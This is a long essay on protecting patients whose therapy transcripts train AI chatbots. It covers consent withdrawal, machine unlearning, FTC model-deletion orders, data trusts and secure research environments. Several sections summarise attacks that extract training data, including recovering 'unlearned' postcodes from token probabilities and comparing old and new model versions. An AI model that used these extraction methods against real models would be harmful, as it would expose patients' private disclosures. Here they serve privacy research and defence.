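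Limiting access to the model probably protects patients more. A company can keep the weights and adapter files private, hide token probabilities, and cap the number of prompts per user. This rules out the most efficient attacks, though Ahmed and colleagues still extracted long passages of famous books from commercial models through their ordinary interfaces. These limits no longer help if someone steals the weights or a future owner releases them, whereas clipping and noise during training still protect the patients.

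## Withdrawing consent after a model has been trained

Suppose the laid-off nurse finished therapy last year and now wants the company to stop using her sessions. The company has to find her transcripts, delete every copy, and decide what to do about any model it has already trained on them.

### Finding the transcript

A company that unlinks therapy transcripts from clients to protect their privacy may be unable to find a particular client's transcripts if she later asks to have them deleted. SimplePractice, for example, can't delete a retained transcript on request, and opting out affects only later sessions. A client has little time to change her mind, because de-identification begins when the therapist signs and locks the note, or after seven days if that comes sooner. SimplePractice doesn't train models on these transcripts, but a company that did would face the same problem.

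The missing link between a client and her transcript also protects her, because the company can't pick out the transcript for a court either. Quill Therapy Solutions' *Do Not Retain Therapy Session Transcripts* argues that a company that can find a client's transcript hasn't really separated it from her, but if the company can't find it, she can no longer have it deleted. Quill sells a competing tool that never records sessions, but the argument is sound.

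The nurse could describe her sessions and ask the company to search for them. A search for mentions of twins and a clinic closure might well succeed, which would show that the transcripts weren't very anonymous. Someone would also have to read other patients' sessions to rule out false matches. A text-therapy platform that keeps the original messages can find a patient's sessions more easily by searching the de-identified copy for the same sentences.

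### Keys and codes

The company could keep a table that matches each transcript's code to a patient. Safe Harbor lists unique codes as identifiers, but HIPAA allows a re-identification code if it isn't derived from information about the patient and the provider doesn't disclose how to reverse it. But an employee, a thief or a court could use the table to reconnect every transcript to a name. Destroying the table a year after treatment ends would limit this risk and give patients a clear deadline for withdrawing.

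The software could instead give each patient a long random code and store only a hash of it, which can't practically be reversed, with the patient's transcripts. If a patient later sent in the code, the company could hash it and delete the matching transcripts. Neither the company nor someone who stole the archive could find the transcripts from the patient's name alone. But the patient might lose the code, a partner might find it, or a court might order the patient to hand it over.

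If all 32 of a patient's sessions carried the same hash, anyone reading the archive could link them, and a person is much easier to identify from 32 sessions than from one. The software could instead compute a different code for each session from a single secret that the patient keeps. But then the company couldn't tell which sessions came from the same patient, and it needs to know that to limit each patient's influence on a model.

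Whichever method the company uses, every copy of the transcript has to include the code. Quill points out that copies may end up in backups, test sets and other companies' systems.

### Retraining without the patient

If the company put one of the nurse's exchanges in a chatbot's prompt as an example, it can delete the example without retraining the model, because the example never changed the model's weights. *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024) proposes adapting models through prompts partly for this reason, although longer prompts require more computation for each request.

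If a company trained a model on a patient's sessions and she withdraws consent, it needs unlearning, which means changing the model so that it behaves as if it had never used them. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) defines this strictly. Because training is partly random, unlearning must produce each possible model with the same probability as training without the person's data would. Retraining from scratch without her sessions meets this definition. Differential privacy limits a patient's influence on the model but doesn't remove it, so it does not meet the definition.

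To retrain a model without a patient's records, a therapy company usually has to repeat only the fine-tuning. Researchers often dismiss retraining as too expensive, which is reasonable for a model trained on trillions of tokens, but fine-tuning uses far less text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. For a model with 8 billion weights and 450 million tokens of therapy text, that is about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per epoch, or roughly 15 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, which rents for a few dollars an hour. Repeating the safety tests and the clinicians' review would probably cost far more than the computing.

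### Training in shards

Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the computation needed for retraining by dividing the data into separate parts, called shards. The company trains one model on each shard and combines the models' predictions. When someone withdraws consent, the company retrains only the model that was trained on that person's data.

Suppose that an archive covers 100,000 patients, divided at random into 20 shards of 5,000, and that training on all of it costs $10,000. If the nurse withdraws, the company retrains one model on the other 4,999 patients in her shard, for about $500. If it handles K withdrawals together, the expected cost is approximately

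cost = full cost × [1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ]

where S is the number of shards.

| Withdrawals handled together | Models to retrain, on average | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $500 |
| 10 | 8 | $4,000 |
| 20 | 13 | $6,400 |
| 60 | 19 | $9,500 |

Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that the savings in retraining time disappear once there are about three times as many deletion requests as shards. They expected around one request per million records, but a news story about a therapy company selling its archive could easily produce hundreds in a week.

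The method also splits each shard into slices, adds them one at a time during training, and saves a copy of the model before each addition. Retraining can then start from the last copy saved before the person's data was added. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, the method was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for eight deletions from a dataset of purchases, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a harder image-recognition task, the method was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and accuracy fell by 19 points.

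The loss was much smaller when each model started from one already trained on other images, a setup closer to fine-tuning. But none of these experiments used a language model. A chatbot built this way would have to combine predictions from 20 models for every token. *SoK* (2026), a review of unlearning methods, notes that adding shards reduces the computation needed for each deletion but leaves more models to train and maintain.

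Sharding also fails if one person's data is spread across too many shards. In an experiment in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021), the text to be removed touched every shard, so sharding saved no retraining. If the company assigned a patient's 32 sessions to 20 shards at random, they would land in about 16 of them. It should instead put all of a patient's sessions in the same shard. It could do this without keeping a link to her name by labeling each transcript with only its shard number, which she would share with 4,999 other people.

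Two newer designs let a company switch off part of a model instead of retraining it. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) trains an adapter's layers one after another on different slices of data. To delete data from the third slice, the company turns off the layers trained on that slice and later ones. A deletion from the first slice disables the whole adapter, so the method trains several versions with the slices in different orders.

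FlexOlmo (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) is a language model built from modules that different data owners can train separately. Removing an owner's module removes all influence of that owner's data, without retraining. A clinic that had trained its own module could withdraw all its patients' records at once, but removing one patient's records would still mean retraining the clinic's module.

### Trying to make a model forget

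Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model instead of retraining it. A common method reverses ordinary training for the withdrawn records while continuing it for the others. It minimizes

loss(retained records) − loss(withdrawn records)

so the model gets worse at predicting the nurse's words and, ideally, no worse at anything else.

Unlearning can hide information without removing it. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the birth years, blood types, Canadian postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 invented people, then used five unlearning methods to remove some of these details. After one of the methods, a model produced only nonsense when asked for the postcodes. But the method had made the correct answers very unlikely, so the researchers could recover up to 97% of the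 "forgotten" postcodes by looking for the least likely letter or digit at each position.

Another method taught the model to decline to answer. When the researchers let it choose only among digits that could form a plausible year, it gave nearly all the birth years correctly. A model retrained without the details did not recover the years this way.

The postcode test covered only five people. The researchers could also see the model's token probabilities and knew the format of a postcode. Someone with only a chat window couldn't use this technique, and a story about a patient's affair has no fixed format to search for. The experiment is still good evidence that a company can't confirm deletion by asking the chatbot about the patient and getting no answer.

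The largest medical test of unlearning found that it usually either failed or ruined the model. In *AMNESIA*, Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights on 8,820 published case notes and questions about them, then tried to make it forget 5% to 25% of the patients. When they chose the patients at random, two of the four methods kept the model useful but hardly reduced its ability to answer questions about those patients. A third made the model forget them, but left it repeating the same tokens. The fourth kept the model working when fewer patients were removed but ruined it at 20% and above.

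With the two methods that preserved the model, its answers to factual questions still contained about 14% of the patients' disease-related terms, and its answers to questions that required reasoning contained 25%. Davoudi and colleagues compared these models with the original rather than with one retrained without the patients' data, so some of the terms may have been good medical guesses. They warn that relying on such methods to honour deletion requests would create "a false sense of privacy compliance".

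Removing many patients with the same illness also harmed the model's performance for those who stayed. After the two less destructive methods removed 2,205 of the 2,669 cancer patients, the model's score on questions about the rest was 0.37, compared with about 0.83 after a much smaller removal. If most trauma patients withdrew from a therapy archive, a chatbot altered in this way might become worse at helping people with trauma. Even the smallest test removed 441 patients, so the results don't show what happens when one person withdraws.

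In *Parameter-Efficient Token Embedding Editing for Clinical Class-Level Unlearning*, Ait Hou, Borad and colleagues (2026) changed 0.19% of the weights in a hospital-records model, after which it almost completely stopped recognizing one category. But they measured only the model's behaviour, and suppressing a category is different from removing a patient's record.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes earlier studies in which rephrasing questions or translating them into other languages recovered information that models had been trained to forget. It also examines how further training can bring such information back, which might happen by accident when a company keeps updating its chatbot. For now, a company that promises to remove a patient's influence from a model should retrain it without that patient's records.

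### When the old model survives

Even retraining can leave patients exposed if someone has kept a copy of the old model. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, compared models from before and after retraining to find out what had been removed. They scored each possible next token by

score = P(new) × [P(old) / P(new)]ʷ

where w sets how much weight the difference gets. Suppose that the old model gives "quarry" a probability of 2% and the new one gives it 0.1%. With w set to 2, its score is 0.001 × 20², or 0.4. A word to which both models give 10% scores only 0.1, so the attacker picks "quarry".

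On a standard set of texts for testing unlearning, this attack recovered 22% of the removed passages exactly from a small model, Phi-1.5, compared with 10% from the old version alone and 0.4% from the new one alone. With the larger Llama-2, the attack raised the rate only from 38% to 44%. Wu and colleagues report that it also worked on simulated medical records. The attacker needs part of the passage and either the weights or the token probabilities of both versions. This is a serious risk for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the old copies. A company that has always kept its model private can avoid most of this risk by deleting the old version.

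### Orders to delete models

The FTC's deletion order in the Cambridge Analytica case covered algorithms derived even partly from data collected illegally from Facebook users, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

In January 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company. Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty* says the company allegedly turned on facial recognition by default and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, after promising to delete them. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied this. The settlement required it to delete the photos and, within 90 days, any models developed with improperly obtained data. A year later it reported that it had done so.

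The closest case to therapy involved Kurbo, a health and wellness platform that WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) marketed to children as young as eight. The government alleged that WW had collected children's personal information without parental consent, and WW had to delete algorithms built with it, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Orders Company to Delete Algorithms* (2022). An article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported five such cases from 2019 onwards, including one against Amazon's camera company Ring. None of the FTC's orders to delete a model seems to have involved psychotherapy records. Its BetterHelp order concerned therapy data, but that case was about advertising.

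In April 2026 the facial-recognition company Clarifai said it had deleted 3 million photos of OkCupid users and the models it had trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). OkCupid had supplied the photos in 2014, in breach of its own privacy policy. The FTC had settled with OkCupid and its owner in March without a fine, and The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* notes that Clarifai was not accused of wrongdoing.

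The FTC may also be losing interest in this remedy. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that people see deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures". The remedy also depends on a company having broken the law, so it does not help a patient who validly consented and later changed her mind.

### Should withdrawal apply only to future use?

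In medical research, withdrawal usually applies only to the future. Researchers stop collecting the person's data and leave it out of new studies, but they don't retract published results or redo old analyses. If people who had bad side effects could erase their data from a drug trial, the drug would look safer than it was. The law often takes a similar approach. Under HIPAA, a patient who revokes an authorization can't undo what the provider already did in reliance on it, and under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier uses unlawful.

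This is a fair rule for a published average, which reveals almost nothing about any one patient and which other researchers may already have relied on. A chatbot is different because the company keeps selling it, and it might repeat a patient's words next year. Each new subscription is arguably a future use of her sessions. The argument from medical research also depends on the person having given valid consent. A patient who agreed only to a clause allowing the use of de-identified data "for any purpose" has a stronger claim to have her sessions removed from existing models.

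Retraining for each withdrawal would be excessive, since the company would have to repeat its safety tests every time. A better rule would require the company to delete the patient's transcripts promptly, leave them out of the next version's training data, and retire the current version by a fixed date, perhaps within a year. The company should first test whether the current version repeats anything from the transcripts, because it can't run that test after deleting them. If the model does repeat something, the company should retire it sooner.

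Companies already have good reason to replace their chatbots often, because the underlying general models keep improving. Leaving the nurse's sessions out of the next version's training data would add very little to its cost, as long as the company can still find those sessions and doesn't train the new model on the old one's output.

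## Data trusts, cooperatives and secure research environments

The laid-off nurse would need a lot of expertise to judge what a company did with her sessions. She would have to know, for example, whether the company had tested its model on patients left out of training, and whether its privacy guarantee covered all her sessions together or each one separately. Even if she understood this, she would have no bargaining power, because a company with 100,000 patients loses almost nothing when one of them leaves.

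### The case for deciding together

If 60,000 of those patients acted through one body, the company could lose more than half of its training data by ignoring them. The body could also hire experts with the knowledge that the nurse lacks. *The Data Governance Act and the EU's move towards facilitating data sharing* describes patients as usually facing a take-it-or-leave-it choice, without the technical knowledge to assess it or the power to change the terms.

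Delacroix and Lawrence made the best-known proposal for collective control in *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019). They point out that people rarely use the legal rights they already have. They cite a study in which some large organisations had never received a request for access to personal data, although people had had the right to make one for over 15 years. Organisations would find it harder to ignore a body that sent thousands of requests at once.

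A data trust or cooperative also lets people decide before they are in distress. They could choose one in advance to represent them and name it when signing up for therapy, instead of agreeing to terms they haven't read.

A majority of members shouldn't be able to give away one patient's secrets, so collective control works best as an additional safeguard, with each patient still free to refuse.

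### Data trusts

In a legal trust, trustees hold something valuable for the benefit of other people. Delacroix and Lawrence propose that people put their data rights, such as the rights to get a copy of their data, move it elsewhere or have it erased, into a trust. The trustees would use these rights to negotiate with companies. The terms of the trust could require the trustees to consult the members on every request or let the trustees decide themselves.

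Trustees have a fiduciary duty of undivided loyalty to the beneficiaries, which is stricter than the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. If a patient sued, the trustees would have to show that they had acted in the patients' interests, whereas normally the person suing has to prove the case. Trustees can accept a salary but can't profit from the trust. Talkspace couldn't act as trustee for its own patients' messages because it also has to make money from them for its owner.

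A strict duty offers less protection if the trustees can't compensate people harmed by their mistakes. Delacroix and Lawrence ask whether trustees should carry liability insurance and who would pay for it, but leave both questions open.

Some proponents of data trusts want many trusts with different terms, so that members can leave one and join another. One trust might allow only university research, while another might license transcripts to companies. When a patient leaves, the trustees could ask companies to erase her data, but the GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions, and erasing a transcript doesn't change a model already trained on it.

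Data trusts also face legal obstacles. The GDPR lets people appoint a non-profit organisation to bring complaints for them, but in 2019 it didn't let them transfer their rights of access, portability and erasure to a trustee. Delacroix and Lawrence thought allowing such transfers would take new legislation. Lawyers advising the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, made the more basic objection that data isn't property and so can't be held in trust. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that the trust would hold the patients' rights, not the data, just as a trust can hold the right to be paid the money in a bank account. This reply helps less in the United States, where patients have few rights over de-identified records to put into a trust.

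The Open Data Institute ran three UK data trust pilots in 2018 and 2019, on food waste, the illegal wildlife trade and city data from Greenwich in London. None used patients' records or set up a legal trust. A later programme led by Delacroix and Lawrence funded three more pilots, one on records held by general practitioners, but it does not seem to have produced a working trust for patients' records.

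The most useful survey of the field is Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021). Its 45 respondents were experts and people who ran data trusts or similar projects. Half of the projects had 1,000 members or fewer, and only one respondent mentioned looking into how trust law might apply. Some experts, impatient to see a working trust, described the idea as "somewhat of a fantasy". *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposed a public trust for AI training data and reported no known project to set one up.

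*Terms of Care* (2026), which is about disability communities, warns that data trusts may also reinforce existing inequalities. A trust gives its trustees a lot of control, and if regulators are underfunded, members may have nobody to turn to when the trustees serve them badly.

### Cooperatives and data altruism

The members of a data cooperative own the organisation that manages their data. The cooperative may manage the data for the members' own benefit or trade it with outsiders (Fink, 2024, *Data cooperative*). Members usually have one vote each, and the cooperative itself is normally liable for its mistakes.

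MIDATA, a Swiss non-profit, is the best example of a health data cooperative. Two universities developed it, and it has operated since 2015. People store their health data in a free account and choose which projects may use it. According to the Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute, a request to use data first goes to an ethics board, then to a vote of all members. If both approve, each person still decides whether to take part.

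It is unclear whether members still vote on every request. Members' rights in MIDATA's *Frequently asked questions* include electing the administration, changing the rules and deciding how to use any profit, but not approving individual projects. MIDATA's *My Data* quotes a February 2026 newspaper article that describes members setting policy and an elected ethics board reviewing the requests.

An account holder can stop sharing data at any time. A member who resigns from the cooperative after September stays a member until the end of the following year, but this affects only their vote. Account holders who never join have the same rights over their data as members.

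MIDATA is still active, but its projects use data very different from therapy transcripts. MIDATA's *Research & Partners* describes projects that include home monitoring after stomach surgery, a tablet app for people with multiple sclerosis and an allergy app. Most of this data is useful in small, structured pieces. A therapy transcript is much easier to recognize and often contains other people's secrets.

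Driver's Seat, a cooperative founded in Colorado in 2019, pooled data from ride-share and delivery drivers and sold summaries to local governments. Drivers had at least 51% of the board seats and were entitled to at least 51% of the profits. A therapy cooperative could copy this, but people short of money would then have the most reason to sell their sessions. MIDATA does not pay people for their data, partly because payment might lead them to report it inaccurately or too often.

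The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, lets non-profits register as data altruism organisations and collect data that people donate for purposes in the general interest, such as health care or scientific research. They must be independent of profit-making companies, keep records of who used the data and why, and make it easy for donors to withdraw consent. Their managers decide who gets the data, within the limits of that consent, and donors don't necessarily get a vote. The organisations must follow the GDPR, and the national authority can remove them from the register. Few have registered. This would suit a collection of therapy transcripts for treatment research better than one for training a commercial chatbot.

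No data trust or cooperative for psychotherapy transcripts seems to exist. Researchers have built shared collections, such as the Ulm Textbank, a German archive from around 1980, but they, not patients, ran it. The donated e-mails in *GEMCo* are closer to data altruism, but the collection is small.

### Secure research environments

A secure research environment is a computer system in which approved people can analyse records but can't copy them out. The institution that runs it usually decides who gets in and is legally responsible for the records. Contracts make researchers and their employers responsible for following the rules.

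The closest working model for therapy is the Clinical Record Interactive Search (CRIS), a research copy of the records of South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust, which is a public health care organisation, not a data trust. Its developers designed the data security and governance rules with people who used the services, according to *Subtyping Service Receipt in Personality Disorder Services in South London*. CRIS includes clinicians' free-text notes as well as coded data. Software removes the identifying details, and the data stay behind the organisation's firewall.

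A committee chaired by a patient oversees every use of CRIS, according to *Ascertaining social worker contacts in routine mental healthcare and describing their distribution*. Researchers don't ask patients for consent, but patients can opt out. In April 2014, CRIS had records on 231,688 patients, according to *Using routine clinical and administrative data to produce a dataset of attendances*. CRIS now covers more than 500,000 patients, and researchers still use it, for example in the 2026 paper *Smoking and obsessive–compulsive symptoms in patients with schizophrenia*.

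CRIS shows that patients can help govern a large mental health archive for many years without preventing research. But CRIS is publicly run, contains clinicians' notes, and is used for research. Patients who accept that might still object to a company training a chatbot on everything they said in therapy.

Keeping records in a secure system doesn't ensure that anyone agreed to how they are used. In May 2025 researchers in London announced Foresight, a model similar to ChatGPT that predicts a patient's next medical event from earlier ones. They were training it on de-identified records of 57 million people in England, according to the NIHR Biomedical Research Centre at UCLH's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*. A month later NHS England paused the project. Ball (2025), in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients*, reports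 concerns that the project may have used the records without the correct permissions. Doctors' organisations said they hadn't known that researchers were training an AI model on GP data collected for COVID-19 research.

The training took place inside NHS England's secure environment, and the dispute was about permission, not a leak. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* still describes the project as "currently paused". A committee like the one at CRIS might have raised the question of permission before training began, which would have been easier than stopping a finished model.

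### Why a model is a new kind of export

Researchers normally take only results, such as tables and charts, out of a secure environment. A staff member reads everything before it leaves and might reject, for example, a table that gives the diagnosis of a group of only three people.

Nobody can check a trained model in this way. Even a small adapter contains many thousands or millions of numbers, and a reader can't tell whether they encode a patient's story. Based on Tan and colleagues' estimate of capacity, a typical adapter could hold about as much information as the plain text of 150 therapy sessions, although ordinary training stores far less.

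*Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found that secure environments had no mature process for checking AI models and relied partly on manual checks that were probably inadequate. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) presented SACRO-ML, software that checks a model both before and after training. It first estimates the disclosure risk, so that researchers don't waste time on a model they won't be able to take out of the environment, and then runs simulated attacks on the finished model.

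### A request for 10,000 transcripts

Suppose that a trust keeps transcripts from 1,200 patients in a secure environment, ten sessions from each. A company asks to fine-tune a model with 8 billion weights on 10,000 of them. The process might go like this:

1. The company applies. It describes the product, explains why synthetic transcripts wouldn't be good enough, and says whether it wants to take out the weights or only use the model inside the environment.
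2. The trust's staff check that the patients have agreed to commercial training. A panel of patients then decides whether this particular product is acceptable.
3. Staff pick 200 patients at random and keep all their sessions out of training. (If they picked sessions instead, most patients would have some sessions in training and some outside it, which would spoil the comparison.) They also decide which tests the model must pass, before anyone has seen a result.
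4. The company sends its model and training code into the environment. At average length, 10,000 sessions come to about 150 million tokens, so one epoch takes roughly five hours on a single H100 chip.
5. Testers who don't work for the company try to extract text from the model and to work out who was in the training set.
6. The panel sees the results and decides what may leave.

Suppose the membership test wrongly flags two of the 200 patients left out of training, or 1%. If training had left no trace, the test would flag about ten of the 1,000 training patients. It flags 176, or 17.6%, the same rate that Ilić and colleagues found for a Llama-2 adapter trained on news. A sample of 200 is small, but even a true false-alarm rate of 3.6%, near the top of the plausible range, would explain only 36 of the flags.

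The testers also prompt the model with what each patient's partner might know. For three of the 1,000 patients, the model adds a true private detail that could not have been guessed. The panel should refuse to release these weights even though the leak rate is only 0.3%, because one of the three might be the nurse, and Kevin might be the person typing.

The company could then retrain the model, clipping each patient's contribution to the training updates and adding noise, and the testers would repeat all their tests. If it passes, the panel still has to decide how the model will leave the secure environment.

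- The weights could stay inside, with the company's customers using the model through a connection that the trust controls. The trust could then switch it off, but it would have to run a commercial service day and night.
- The company could take the weights under a contract that bans sharing them and requires it to delete them by a fixed date. The next version would leave out anyone who had withdrawn.
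- The company could publish the weights. Nobody could recall them afterwards, and anyone could attack them with better methods in five years' time.

The second option seems the most practical for a commercial chatbot, but it depends on the company keeping its word. *From policy to practice in data governance and responsible data stewardship* (Powar, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) found that organisations managing shared data often rely on contracts and manual oversight once someone else is using the data. The trust would therefore need the right to inspect the company's systems and enough money to go to court.

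### Representation, money and reluctant companies

The patients on a panel may differ from those in the archive, because people who volunteer for committees tend to have spare time and an interest in research. Since willingness to share data varies with ethnicity and deprivation, a panel of enthusiasts could approve projects that many patients would reject. Delacroix and Lawrence similarly worry that trusts will mostly help people who already understand the risks. They consider assigning everyone else to a publicly funded default trust, as some countries do with pensions, but warn that this is paternalistic and that leaving would have to be very easy.

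A therapy archive could instead choose panel members by lot, pay them and replace some of them each year. It should also publish how many requests the panel refuses, because a panel that approves every request gives patients no protection.

Funding is a harder problem. Most projects in the 2021 survey relied on grants, public funds or private investment, and only a quarter earned any income. MIDATA charges its members a one-time fee of 40 Swiss francs, so even 10,000 members would bring in only 400,000 francs. A trust that charged companies for access would have more money, but also an incentive to approve their applications. Charging for each application, whatever the outcome, would weaken that incentive, though companies might stop applying to a trust that often refused.

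The biggest obstacle is that companies with archives have little reason to join. Talkspace can already train on its de-identified messages, so if it gave a patients' organization the power to refuse, it would lose control and gain little except public trust.

Patients could get around this by building their own archive. If a few thousand people retrieved their messages and donated them, a trust could offer developers transcripts of real text-based therapy with proper consent. But the donated copies would need strong protection against subpoenas and theft, and Talkspace could keep using the originals.

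Large customers have more influence over the original records. An employer or insurer could require in its contract that a patient panel approve any use of the records for training, much as New York City restricted the use of teenagers' data. Talkspace would have to weigh the value of the training data against the loss of a contract that covers thousands of people.
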